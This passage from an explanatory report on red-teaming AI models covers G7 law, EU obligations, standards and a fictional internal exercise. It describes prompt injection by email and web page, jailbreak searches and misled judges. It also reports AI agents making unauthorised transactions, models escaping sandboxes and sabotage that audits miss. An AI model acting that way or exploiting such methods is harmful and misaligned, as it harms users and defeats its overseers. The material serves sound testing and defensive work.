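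Finally, someone must be able to delay the release. This matters most when there is no complete fix, as is common with AI models. The company can then hold the system back, restrict who uses it or accept the risk. Anthropic restricted its Chrome pilot to 1,000 users while some attacks still worked. In the sabotage experiment, Bowman's verdict on the saboteurs included "Would try hard to block broad deployment." But an auditor who can only try to block a release depends on whoever decides. The Hiroshima code does not give the red team a veto. A company that wants to call its red-teaming a control should be able to name the person who can stop a release and the findings that would make them do it.

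### Control and assurance

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) distinguishes a control's functionality, the strength of the protection it provides, from its assurance, the confidence people can have in that protection. Red-teaming can contribute to both, though a single exercise may serve one purpose well and the other badly.

Red-teaming works as a security control if the team finds serious flaws and the company fixes them, even if nobody outside the company ever hears about it. It is useful evidence for outsiders only if they can judge the work, which requires knowing what the attackers tried, which safeguards were on and what the developer left out of the published account. A customer who reads only that the company "conducted extensive red-teaming" could not judge it, even if the team had found forty serious flaws and the company had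 fixed them all.

The two purposes can also conflict. A long list of findings helps a team improve the system but makes it harder for the company to reassure buyers, which gives the company a reason to stop testing early.

Even an honest and detailed finding shows only that a particular attack worked on a particular version of the system, and a successful retest shows only that the attack no longer works. Neither shows that the system is safe or lawful. A model could resist every attack its developer tried, and the developer could still have broken privacy law when collecting the training data. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, states that a red-team finding does not establish "compliance, safety, or legality". Janssen is writing about red teams that challenge a company's AI strategy, and the method proposed has not yet been tested in practice. The same limit still applies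 to attacks on models.

Developers can make their internal red-teaming more useful as evidence. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders could check a company's results more accurately if they knew its methods, including whether it tested a specially trained variant of the model. Continued access to the version the company tested would let outsiders repeat the tests.

Planting flaws is another way to build confidence in a red team, because a company can count how many planted flaws the team misses but not how many real ones. Anthropic had cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its current models were unlikely to sabotage the company, and Treutlein and colleagues ran their experiment to test how reliable those audits were. Their result supports using the audits as evidence against open sabotage, but not against sabotage that a model hides.

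## Which laws and standards turn the request into a duty?

Among the G7 jurisdictions, only the European Union has a law that requires developers to red-team their own AI models, and it applies to just a few companies. California requires large developers to publish and follow plans for handling catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests. The US federal government no longer requires companies to report red-team results. Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada rely on guidance.

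The table shows the position in December 2026. France, Germany and Italy share the EU rules.

| Jurisdiction | Who has a duty | What they must test | Is internal testing enough? | What they must document | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model, including by adversarial testing | Probably under the AI Act; usually not under its Code of Practice | Methods, results and safeguards, for the regulator | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
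| United States (federal) | Nobody in general | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing | None |
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | Yes | A public framework, and a public report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same developers as in California | Much the same risks | Yes | Much the same documents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
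| Japan | Nobody, as far as testing goes | Nothing specific | Guidance allows it | Answers to government requests | No fines, but the government can disclose non-compliance |
| United Kingdom | Nobody under an AI statute | Nothing specific | Guidance prefers independent testers | Nothing specific | None |
| Canada | Nobody under an AI statute | Nothing specific | A voluntary code also asks for outside audits of public systems | Nothing specific | None |

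### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever that company is located (scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Systemic risk is the risk of a very capable model seriously harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

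These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. According to *Article 55*, as reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, this includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 55 doesn't use the term "red-teaming", but an annex on technical documentation, also on that site, calls for a detailed description of any "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)".

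That wording suggests that internal testing can be enough. Recital 114, part of the Act's preamble, likewise refers to "internal or independent external testing". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties, so a provider could not rely on this one alone. Still, Article 55 does not require external testers. On this point the binding law is less demanding than the voluntary Hiroshima code, in which the G7 calls for both internal and external testing.

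### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the EU's more detailed expectations for general-purpose AI (GPAI) in its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55 until a harmonised European standard exists, while other providers must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, and the Commission reports that most of them have signed.

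The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code. If a company refuses to sign the Code, the Commission will probably still compare its methods with those in the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice and thinks it may shape expectations outside Europe too.

Signatories promise to evaluate their models before putting them on the market. The Code lists red-teaming as one possible method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, so a signatory could in principle choose another. But the evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and must check whether safeguards survive "adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model. It is hard to see how a company could do that without red-teaming.

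The Code is much more specific than the G7 about the quality of the work:

- **Skill.** The evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. A suitable background would be a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field.
- **Access.** They should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its chains of thought and internal activity.
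- **Time.** For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate.
- **Resources.** They need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can spot a software bug that makes the model look weaker than it is.

These conditions apply to internal teams as well as outsiders. An employer that gave its red team two days and a production version of the model would not meet them.

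Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The company must support this claim with benchmark scores and a comparison of the two models' features. The second is for a company that searches early but finds no one qualified. It may then rely on its own tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exceptions are reasonable, though a company could stretch the first to cover a long series of small updates.

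Another weakness, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outsiders without explaining what that means in practice. The text gives examples, such as access to a model's internal activity, but a company and an evaluator could still disagree about which kinds of access a test needs.

#### Attacks on the company's own systems

The Code separately covers red-teaming of a company's networks and offices. Under its security commitment, signatories say which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and adopt protections to match. They must also get assurance that the protections work. One listed measure is "frequent red-teaming as appropriate", to test who can enter the network and buildings and to find gaps. Others are bug bounties, integrity tests for staff and, if the company lacks the expertise, regular security reviews by outsiders.

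The EU Code explicitly lists red-teaming among its security measures, unlike Action 6 of the G7's Hiroshima code. It does not specify who should carry out the red-teaming, so an internal team would suffice. A company may also substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice. The entire security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

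#### The report to the regulator

Before release, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains how the company ran and scored each evaluation, what resources its internal and external evaluators had, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its best results, although five samples would not reveal a rare failure.

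### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market, which for many companies would be worse than the fine.

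The AI Office describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't sufficient. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must provide access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The Commission can therefore repeat a company's red-teaming instead of just reading about it.

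So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and what the companies had changed in response.

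Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results. Its ability to do so may depend on staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter. The study found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

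The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. These are systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and their providers must show that the systems are accurate, robust and secure. Some can do so through internal checks, while others need an outside assessment. Lawfare pointed out during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so it was not a good reason for companies that provide those models to put off red-teaming.

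### The United States

The US federal government came closest to requiring red-teaming in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of their red-team tests. The order did not require companies to run these tests, but a company with no results would have had to tell the government so. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require regular reports, but it never issued a final version. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

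An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, and on paper a company can decline to take part. The order concerns testing by the government, so it would not oblige a developer to run its own red team.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important state law. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with annual revenues over $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists governance, cybersecurity practices and how the company follows national and international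 standards among the contents.

They must also publish a report with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the report must give the results of the company's risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". A company that relies on internal testing can therefore report that it used no outside evaluators and still comply. A system card that contains the information is enough. An earlier draft would also have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators dropped them before the bill passed.

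SB 53 can make a company's own promises binding, although it does not itself require red-teaming. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework says that an internal red team will attack every model before release, skipping that step breaks the law. The same could apply to a framework that commits the company to following the Hiroshima code. The drawback is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise as little as possible.

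Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) also describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements, and a duty to send the state a summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months. A developer that claimed "extensive red-teaming" for weapons risks after a single afternoon of testing would be taking a legal risk in California that it does not take under the G7 code.

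Neither California's law nor the EU's Code is a good guide to red-teaming an ordinary product. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Help with weapons of mass destruction could qualify, but an agent that deletes one user's email, like the one in Anthropic's browser test, would not. The EU's Code is somewhat broader. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and calls for companies to look for others.

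New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach as amended. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it lets developers choose how to test their systems.

### Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada

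Japan has the most detailed official advice on red-teaming in the G7, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Its AI Safety Institute published a guide in September 2024 that explains how to plan an exercise, carry out the attacks, and report and fix what the team finds. The guide is for systems built on language models, and it allows a company to use its own staff, outside experts or both. The institute recommends an exercise before release and further ones afterwards.

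Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It allows the government to request information, issue guidance and disclose non-compliance, but contains no fines for companies (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Publicity may still have some influence on a company that sells to Japanese businesses or the state.

The United Kingdom has no comprehensive AI statute. Existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, apply five general principles within their own fields, and the AI Security Institute tests advanced models in cooperation with their developers. The government's most specific text on testing is a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025. It calls for developers to test every model and system before release as part of a security assessment, and recommends using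 independent testers with relevant skills. A company that relied only on its own red team would therefore depart from British guidance without breaking any AI law.

Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The federal text that most directly addresses red-teaming is a voluntary code for generative AI, published in September 2023, a month before the G7 code. Signatories commit to using adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities, and those whose systems are available to the public also commit to third-party audits before release. Canada therefore asks for more outside scrutiny than California does, but it cannot fine signatories that don't comply.

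### Technical standards and control catalogues

Standards bodies and companies have also included red-teaming in their documents, but these documents don't bind developers on their own. A standard gains force when a law refers to it, a customer puts it in a contract, or a company seeks certification under it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its 2024 supplement on generative AI are voluntary. The supplement suggests red-teaming against threats such as prompt injection and data poisoning. US federal agencies do, however, have to use NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for those agencies, requires the catalogue's control on red-team exercises for services handling more sensitive data, although NIST does not select it by default. An AI company that wants to sell such a service to the US government may therefore have to red-team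 its computer systems, though not necessarily its model.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can have an outside body certify that they meet it, and some customers ask for the certificate. The standard requires companies to define how they verify their systems but lets them choose the methods, so a certificate does not prove that anyone has red-teamed the model. ISO and IEC have also begun work on a red-teaming document in their series on testing AI.

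ETSI, a European standards body, based its baseline security requirements for AI, now European standard EN 304 223, on the British code. Following EN 304 223 does not give a company a presumption of compliance under Article 55, because ETSI did not write it as a *harmonised* standard, which is one written at the Commission's request to support the Act.

Microsoft has gone further than the official bodies in making AI red-teaming a numbered control. In Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security*, part of its security guidance for cloud customers, control AI-7 is "Perform continuous AI Red Teaming", with a rating of "must have". Customers should:

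- set goals for each exercise and concentrate on the riskiest components
- run automated attacks whenever they update the system, and fuller exercises every month or quarter
- involve developers, security staff and subject experts
- record the attack success rate and rank the findings by severity
- fix the flaws and then test again

The last step makes AI-7 more than an inspection. Microsoft also matches AI-7 to entries in older catalogues, including NIST's controls for penetration testing, fixing flaws and scanning for vulnerabilities, which helps a company fit AI red-teaming into its existing audits. But an ordinary penetration test wouldn't necessarily satisfy AI-7, since it may not test the model at all. "Must have" is only Microsoft's opinion, and its advice is mostly for businesses that build applications on models, such as a shop with a chatbot.

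The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) for companies that train AI models. It asks them for an independent assessment at least once a year, done by people separate from the teams that build and run the system, with adversarial testing "where applicable". It also suggests red-teaming again at the end of the process to confirm that a repair has worked. That would give an internal red team a clear role even in a company that pays outsiders for its main assessment.

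### Scoring the national rules

A detailed guide and a vague law are hard to compare, so Prabhakar and colleagues have proposed a way to score national AI policies. Its 25 criteria, grouped into five categories, include "Red Teaming and Auditing". For this one, an evaluator considers whether a country's policies provide for testing before and after release, whether the testers have enough independence and access, and whether bad results lead to fixes. The evaluator scores each part of a criterion from 1, where a search finds no relevant provision, to 5, where the rules specify who must do what and how.

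The method's main strength is that it scores legal force as a separate criterion. Japan could score well for the detail of its guide and poorly for enforceability, and a reader would see both scores. A country's total score is much less informative about red-teaming. Each category counts for a fifth of the total, and red-teaming is one of five criteria in its category, so it makes up 4%. Going from no red-teaming rules to a complete set would raise a country's total by only 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

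The framework is incomplete for comparing the G7 because it does not cover Canada and leaves out state and regional law unless the evaluator decides otherwise. By default, the United States would therefore get no credit for SB 53, the strongest American law on the subject. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that they measure written policies, not what companies do.

### Selling in every G7 market

A developer with a very capable model and more than $500 million in revenue can plan around the European rules, since they are the strictest on testing, and then add the American paperwork. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it would need to do roughly the following:

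1. Have a qualified internal team attack the model, with and without its safeguards, and allow about 20 business days for most evaluations.
2. Bring in independent evaluators as well, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies.
3. Red-team its own networks and buildings, or justify an equivalent measure.
4. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the Model Report to the AI Office before release.
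5. Publish a framework and a report on the model for California, send the state its regular summaries, and prepare the equivalent documents for New York.

A company that hasn't signed can try to persuade the Commission that its internal testing is enough, which would save it the cost of outside evaluators. But it risks finding out after release that the Commission disagrees.

A company can reuse much of its evidence in both its G7 and EU reports, but it can't simply copy one report into the other. CeSIA, the French safety group, compared the questions in the G7's reporting framework with the EU rules and found that 80% of them concern matters the EU also covers, according to OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Of those, 58% have strong or partial alignment, or about 46% of all the questions. The AI Office receives its report in confidence, while the Californian and G7 reports are public. The company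 therefore has to remove details that would help an attacker from the public reports, without giving a misleading account of what its red team found.

The same developer needs no further red-teaming to satisfy an AI statute in Japan, the United Kingdom or Canada. A small company whose model falls below the European and American thresholds has no specific legal duty to red-team it in any G7 country, unless the model goes into a regulated product or a customer insists on red-teaming.

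## How is an internal red-team exercise run?

An internal red-team exercise starts with choosing which attackers to imitate and leads to a decision about whether to release the system. No standard settles what should happen in between. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveys industry exercises and the research literature, and finds that significant questions remain about what the term means. It provides a bank of questions for teams to answer when they plan an exercise, and warns that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

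Companies have since described more of what they do. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team drew eight lessons from its work. The models it attacked are now out of date, but most of the lessons are about organising the testing and still fit what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in late 2026.

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A company's new assistant reads customers' email and books their travel with a stored payment card. Before launch, six employees spend two weeks attacking it.

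| Step | Who decides | What record the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model and scope | Product owner and head of security | Signed list of attackers, forbidden outcomes and exclusions, with the conditions for release |
| 2. Version and access | Red-team lead | Version numbers of the model, instructions, filters and tools |
| 3. Team | Red-team lead | Each tester's skills and any earlier work on the product |
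| 4. Test environment | Security engineer | Settings, and checks that nothing can reach real systems |
| 5. Search for flaws | Each tester, within the scope | Log of every attempt, including the failures |
| 6. Severity rating | Red-team lead; the head of security settles disputes | One entry per finding |
| 7. Fix | Engineering manager | The change, its owner and its date |
| 8. Retest | Testers who did not write the fix | Results for the old attack and for new variants |
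| 9. Release | Product owner and head of security, who must both agree | Signed decision, with open findings and restrictions |
| 10. Repetition | Head of security | Results of each rerun |

### Choosing the attackers

The threat model comes first because it determines which attacks are worth trying. Microsoft's team breaks each case into five parts: the system, the person using it, that person's techniques, the weakness and the resulting harm. The person may be an attacker or an ordinary customer who causes a failure by accident. The team's first lesson is to begin with what the system can do and where people will use it. An assistant that spends money needs different tests from a chatbot that writes poems, even if both run on the same model.

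For the most capable models, this step is a research project in itself. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra, it considered biological and chemical threats from lone individuals, organised groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. It wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed them only to selected outsiders for feedback. In cybersecurity, it concentrated on three disasters: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It also considered harmful actions that Astra might take without a user asking.

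Threat models change as AI systems become more capable. By November 2026, OpenAI had one for AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer model's system card, has a separate section on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate threat models for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

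Grzelak and colleagues report that threat intelligence specialists at Google study real attackers and pass their methods to the red team, which builds test scenarios from them. They also advise companies to inventory their models, datasets and tools before planning any attacks, because a company can't protect a system it doesn't know it has.

The scope must also define failure. Majumdar and colleagues recommend asking a system's owners what they absolutely cannot allow it to do, because the answers often reveal unstated assumptions. The definition can change between versions of the same product. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that the newer model may look for vulnerabilities in source code. A tester who got a model to do this would therefore have had a finding only against Fable 5.

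The travel company chose three attackers: a stranger who could email the customer but had no access to the account, a dishonest hotel that controlled its own web page, and a customer trying to cheat the company. The owners said the assistant must never spend money without approval, send private documents to outsiders, or delete email. They left out attacks on the company's servers, which its security staff test separately.

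They also set the conditions for release before anyone had found a flaw. The company would not launch with an open critical finding, and it could launch with an open high-severity finding only if it removed the feature that made the attack possible. Setting these conditions early helps because almost any flaw looks more acceptable when there is a launch date to meet.

### Fixing the target and the level of access

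A company may change its model, instructions and filters several times in the weeks before launch, so a red team has to record exactly what it attacked. It also has to choose which safeguards to leave on.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates why the choice of which variant to test matters, although SecureBio is an outside organisation. SecureBio tested one variant of the model with the biological classifiers switched off, one with no biological safeguards at all, and some with the full set that customers would get. In a test about evading biological screening, an early variant without classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same condition. The variants with full safeguards always refused. A team would have missed that one layer of safeguards had failed if it had tested only the full product, and would have overstated the danger to the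 public if it had tested only the weakened variant.

What testers find also depends on how much of the system they can see. OpenAI's red-teamers had an inside view of Astra, which made flaws easier to find, but a customer might not be able to find the same ones. If the threat model assumes an attacker with no inside knowledge, the team should repeat any successful attack using only what that attacker would see.

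The travel company froze its third release candidate for the exercise. Testers could read the assistant's reasoning and logs, and switch off the filter that scans incoming email. They recorded every finding as "filter on" or "filter off", and only a flaw that worked with the filter on could count as critical.

### Putting together a team

A team of security engineers will mostly find security flaws. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for clashes of values, and specialists in the field for effects on real users. They cite research in which most employees who did red-teaming had limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and most testing was in English only.

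Microsoft's team reached a similar view. Its fifth lesson is that people remain crucial, because judging an answer can take subject knowledge, familiarity with a culture or emotional intelligence. In one case study, the team examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, which no security scanner could assess. But the seventh lesson is that language models also make existing security risks worse. In another case, the team found a weakness in an outdated video-processing component, which an ordinary security tester would be more likely to notice than a psychologist.

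The six testers at the travel company were two security engineers, a machine-learning engineer, a payment-fraud specialist, a former travel agent and a language specialist who worked in Spanish and Japanese. None had helped build the assistant. They worked for two weeks, or 60 working days between them. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days, twice as long, as appropriate for most tests, but it covers only the most capable models and would not apply to a travel assistant.

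### Building somewhere safe to attack

The test environment has to be realistic enough for the model to behave as it would in real use, and isolated enough that a successful attack harms nobody. For Astra, OpenAI simulated workplaces with messaging, email, browsing, project-management and sales applications. It gave the model ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and files that were easy to confuse. Each task could still be completed safely, so the model could not fail just because the task was impossible.

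Small mistakes in the environment can spoil a test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. Staff who read the transcripts noticed that some versions of the model had worked out there was only one from the name of a setting, which included "single_true". A red team could make the same mistake by giving a fake mailbox a name like "attack-test-12".

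Models that are good at hacking are difficult to isolate, and some have escaped from their test environments. OpenAI says it has since strengthened the network isolation around its riskier research, and that automated tests continuously check the boundaries of its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run.

The travel company created 40 mailboxes for imaginary customers and filled them with ordinary receipts, newsletters and family messages. It connected the assistant to a copy of the booking system that could not issue tickets and gave it a payment card that could not be charged. Outgoing email went to a folder that only the testers could open. On the first morning, a security engineer tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the environment, and the team recorded the check.

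### Searching with people and machines

People are good at inventing new kinds of attack and at noticing when an answer is wrong in a way nobody anticipated, but they are slow. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual testing as costly, hard to repeat often and inconsistent between testers. Google DeepMind (2025) says it built an automated system to search for prompt injections in Gemini because finding them by hand was slow and inefficient, especially when the models changed so quickly.

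Automated attackers can try thousands of variations overnight, and one of Microsoft's lessons from red-teaming is that automation helps a team cover more of the possible risks. Another is that red-teaming differs from running safety benchmarks, because a benchmark cannot reveal a kind of harm that its designers hadn't thought of. Small teams may be encouraged by Microsoft's lesson that attackers don't need advanced mathematics or access to a model's inner workings to break an AI system, since simple methods often work at least as well.

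OpenAI's work on Astra shows how different automated methods complement each other. It used three:

- **Reruns of old jailbreaks.** OpenAI found no material decline in the model's resistance. Old cybersecurity jailbreaks did not produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome.
- **Systematic variations on old attacks.** These also failed to produce a successful exploit on the benchmark.
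- **Searches for new methods.** These found additional jailbreaks that drew out help with exploit development.

If OpenAI had stopped after the first two, it would have had a clean result and a vulnerable model.

Such searches use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated work on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, in units based on Nvidia's older A100 chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours spent looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. The Astra figure leaves out the computing power used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says that its attackers have become more efficient, so the lower figure doesn't mean that OpenAI tried less hard. Computing power can't replace a specialist's judgement, and neither figure measures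 how many people took part or how long they worked.

OpenAI trains its models to resist attacks from systems such as GPT-Red, its automated red-teamer, so a test that used only those attackers might measure how well a model had learned their attack patterns. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose attacks it had kept out of the training data.

Subject specialists cost more per hour than general testers or machines, but they can tell whether an answer that looks dangerous would work. When SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI, one response on evading biological screening earned full marks on both of the test's criteria, the first response SecureBio had seen do so. Its experts reviewed the response and found possible problems with efficiency and reliability, so they could not be sure that it was practical. Specialists can also spot an answer that looks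 harmless to a layperson but contains a detail an attacker was missing.

Automated testing needs a judge as well as an attacker. Grzelak and colleagues suggest using a second model as the judge and giving it a full description of the result the developer wants. They caution that an attack can pass through the first model and mislead the judge too. A judge that flags a harmless response wastes a person's time, and one that passes a harmful response hides a flaw.

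At the travel company, the machine-learning engineer ran 12,000 automated attacks over two nights. The judge flagged 310 of them. Testers read all 310 and found that 190 were false alarms and the other 120 were successful attacks that exploited nine separate flaws. They also read a random sample of 200 attacks the judge had not flagged and found that two had succeeded. If 1% of all the unflagged attacks succeeded, the judge missed about as many successes as it caught. The sample was too small for a reliable estimate, but the result led the team to rewrite the judge's instructions and run it again.

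The human testers found 17 flaws, three of which the automated attacks had also found, bringing the combined total to 23. The overlap was small because the two methods covered different areas. The automated attacks did best with hidden instructions on web pages, where small changes in wording mattered. The fraud specialist found that an email posing as a hotel could make the assistant pay for a room the customer hadn't approved. The former travel agent sent fake notices of schedule changes and got the assistant to cancel real flights. The engineers would not have thought to try that, because they did not know what a genuine notice looked like.

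### Recording and rating the findings

A finding is useful only if someone else can reproduce it. Reproducing one is harder with AI than with ordinary software because a model's responses vary. OpenAI asks the outside firms that attack its models to hand over every step and response in an attack so that its engineers can repeat it. An internal team needs at least the same information, plus the version it tested, the safeguards that were on, and how often the attack worked when repeated. Failed attempts are worth keeping too, because they show what the team tried.

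Engineers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first. OpenAI assesses the jailbreaks from those outside firms in two stages. It first measures how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks across its policies. If the jailbreak unlocks any, OpenAI then checks how much of its ability the model keeps, since some jailbreaks get a model to cooperate but make its answers worse. For cybersecurity, OpenAI screens each jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench before running the whole benchmark. It gives priority to attacks that people could reuse widely, but also records narrower ones that would help with an important step towards serious harm.

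That system suits weapons and hacking better than social harms. Microsoft's sixth lesson is that such harms are common but difficult to measure. Its team tested an image generator for gender bias, for example. A single picture proves little about bias, so a tester has to look at many to see a pattern. A severity scale that considers only the worst single response would rate that kind of flaw too low.

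The travel company used four severity levels. A critical finding let a stranger take money or private documents without any action by the customer. A high-severity finding caused serious harm but needed unusual conditions, or exposed less sensitive information. Medium findings caused inconvenience that the customer could reverse, and low ones were mostly confusing or rude answers. The product owner wanted to lower the rating of the unauthorised hotel payment because it had worked in only three of 50 repeats. The head of security kept it at critical because a criminal can send the same email to thousands of customers.

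The published account is usually much shorter than the internal log. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes that its safety scores come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red-teaming. Readers can see how the scores changed from one model to the next, but they cannot learn from them what human attackers found. Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 and described how the safeguards worked.

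### Fixing and attacking again

When people report jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces the attack, adds a mitigation and tests again. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra provides unusually exact dates for such a cycle. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings, including the missing refusals, on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the updated variant refused every request in the screening-evasion test. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

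The finding therefore changed what OpenAI released, but it may not have protected anyone from an attack, since the variants with full safeguards had refused the requests all along. The fix restored a second layer of protection in case the first one failed.

Some fixes only reduce a problem. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. This fell to 7.4% when OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A written policy clearly helps prevent unauthorised transactions, but a company that wants a guarantee should put the confirmation step where the model cannot skip it.

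A fix can also make the model refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI's extra training made Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on the most serious biological requests, raising the score from 0.943 to 0.998. On harmless biological requests, the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 0.989 to 0.978. That seems a reasonable trade for a model with such dangerous abilities, but developers won't know they are making it unless they also test harmless requests.

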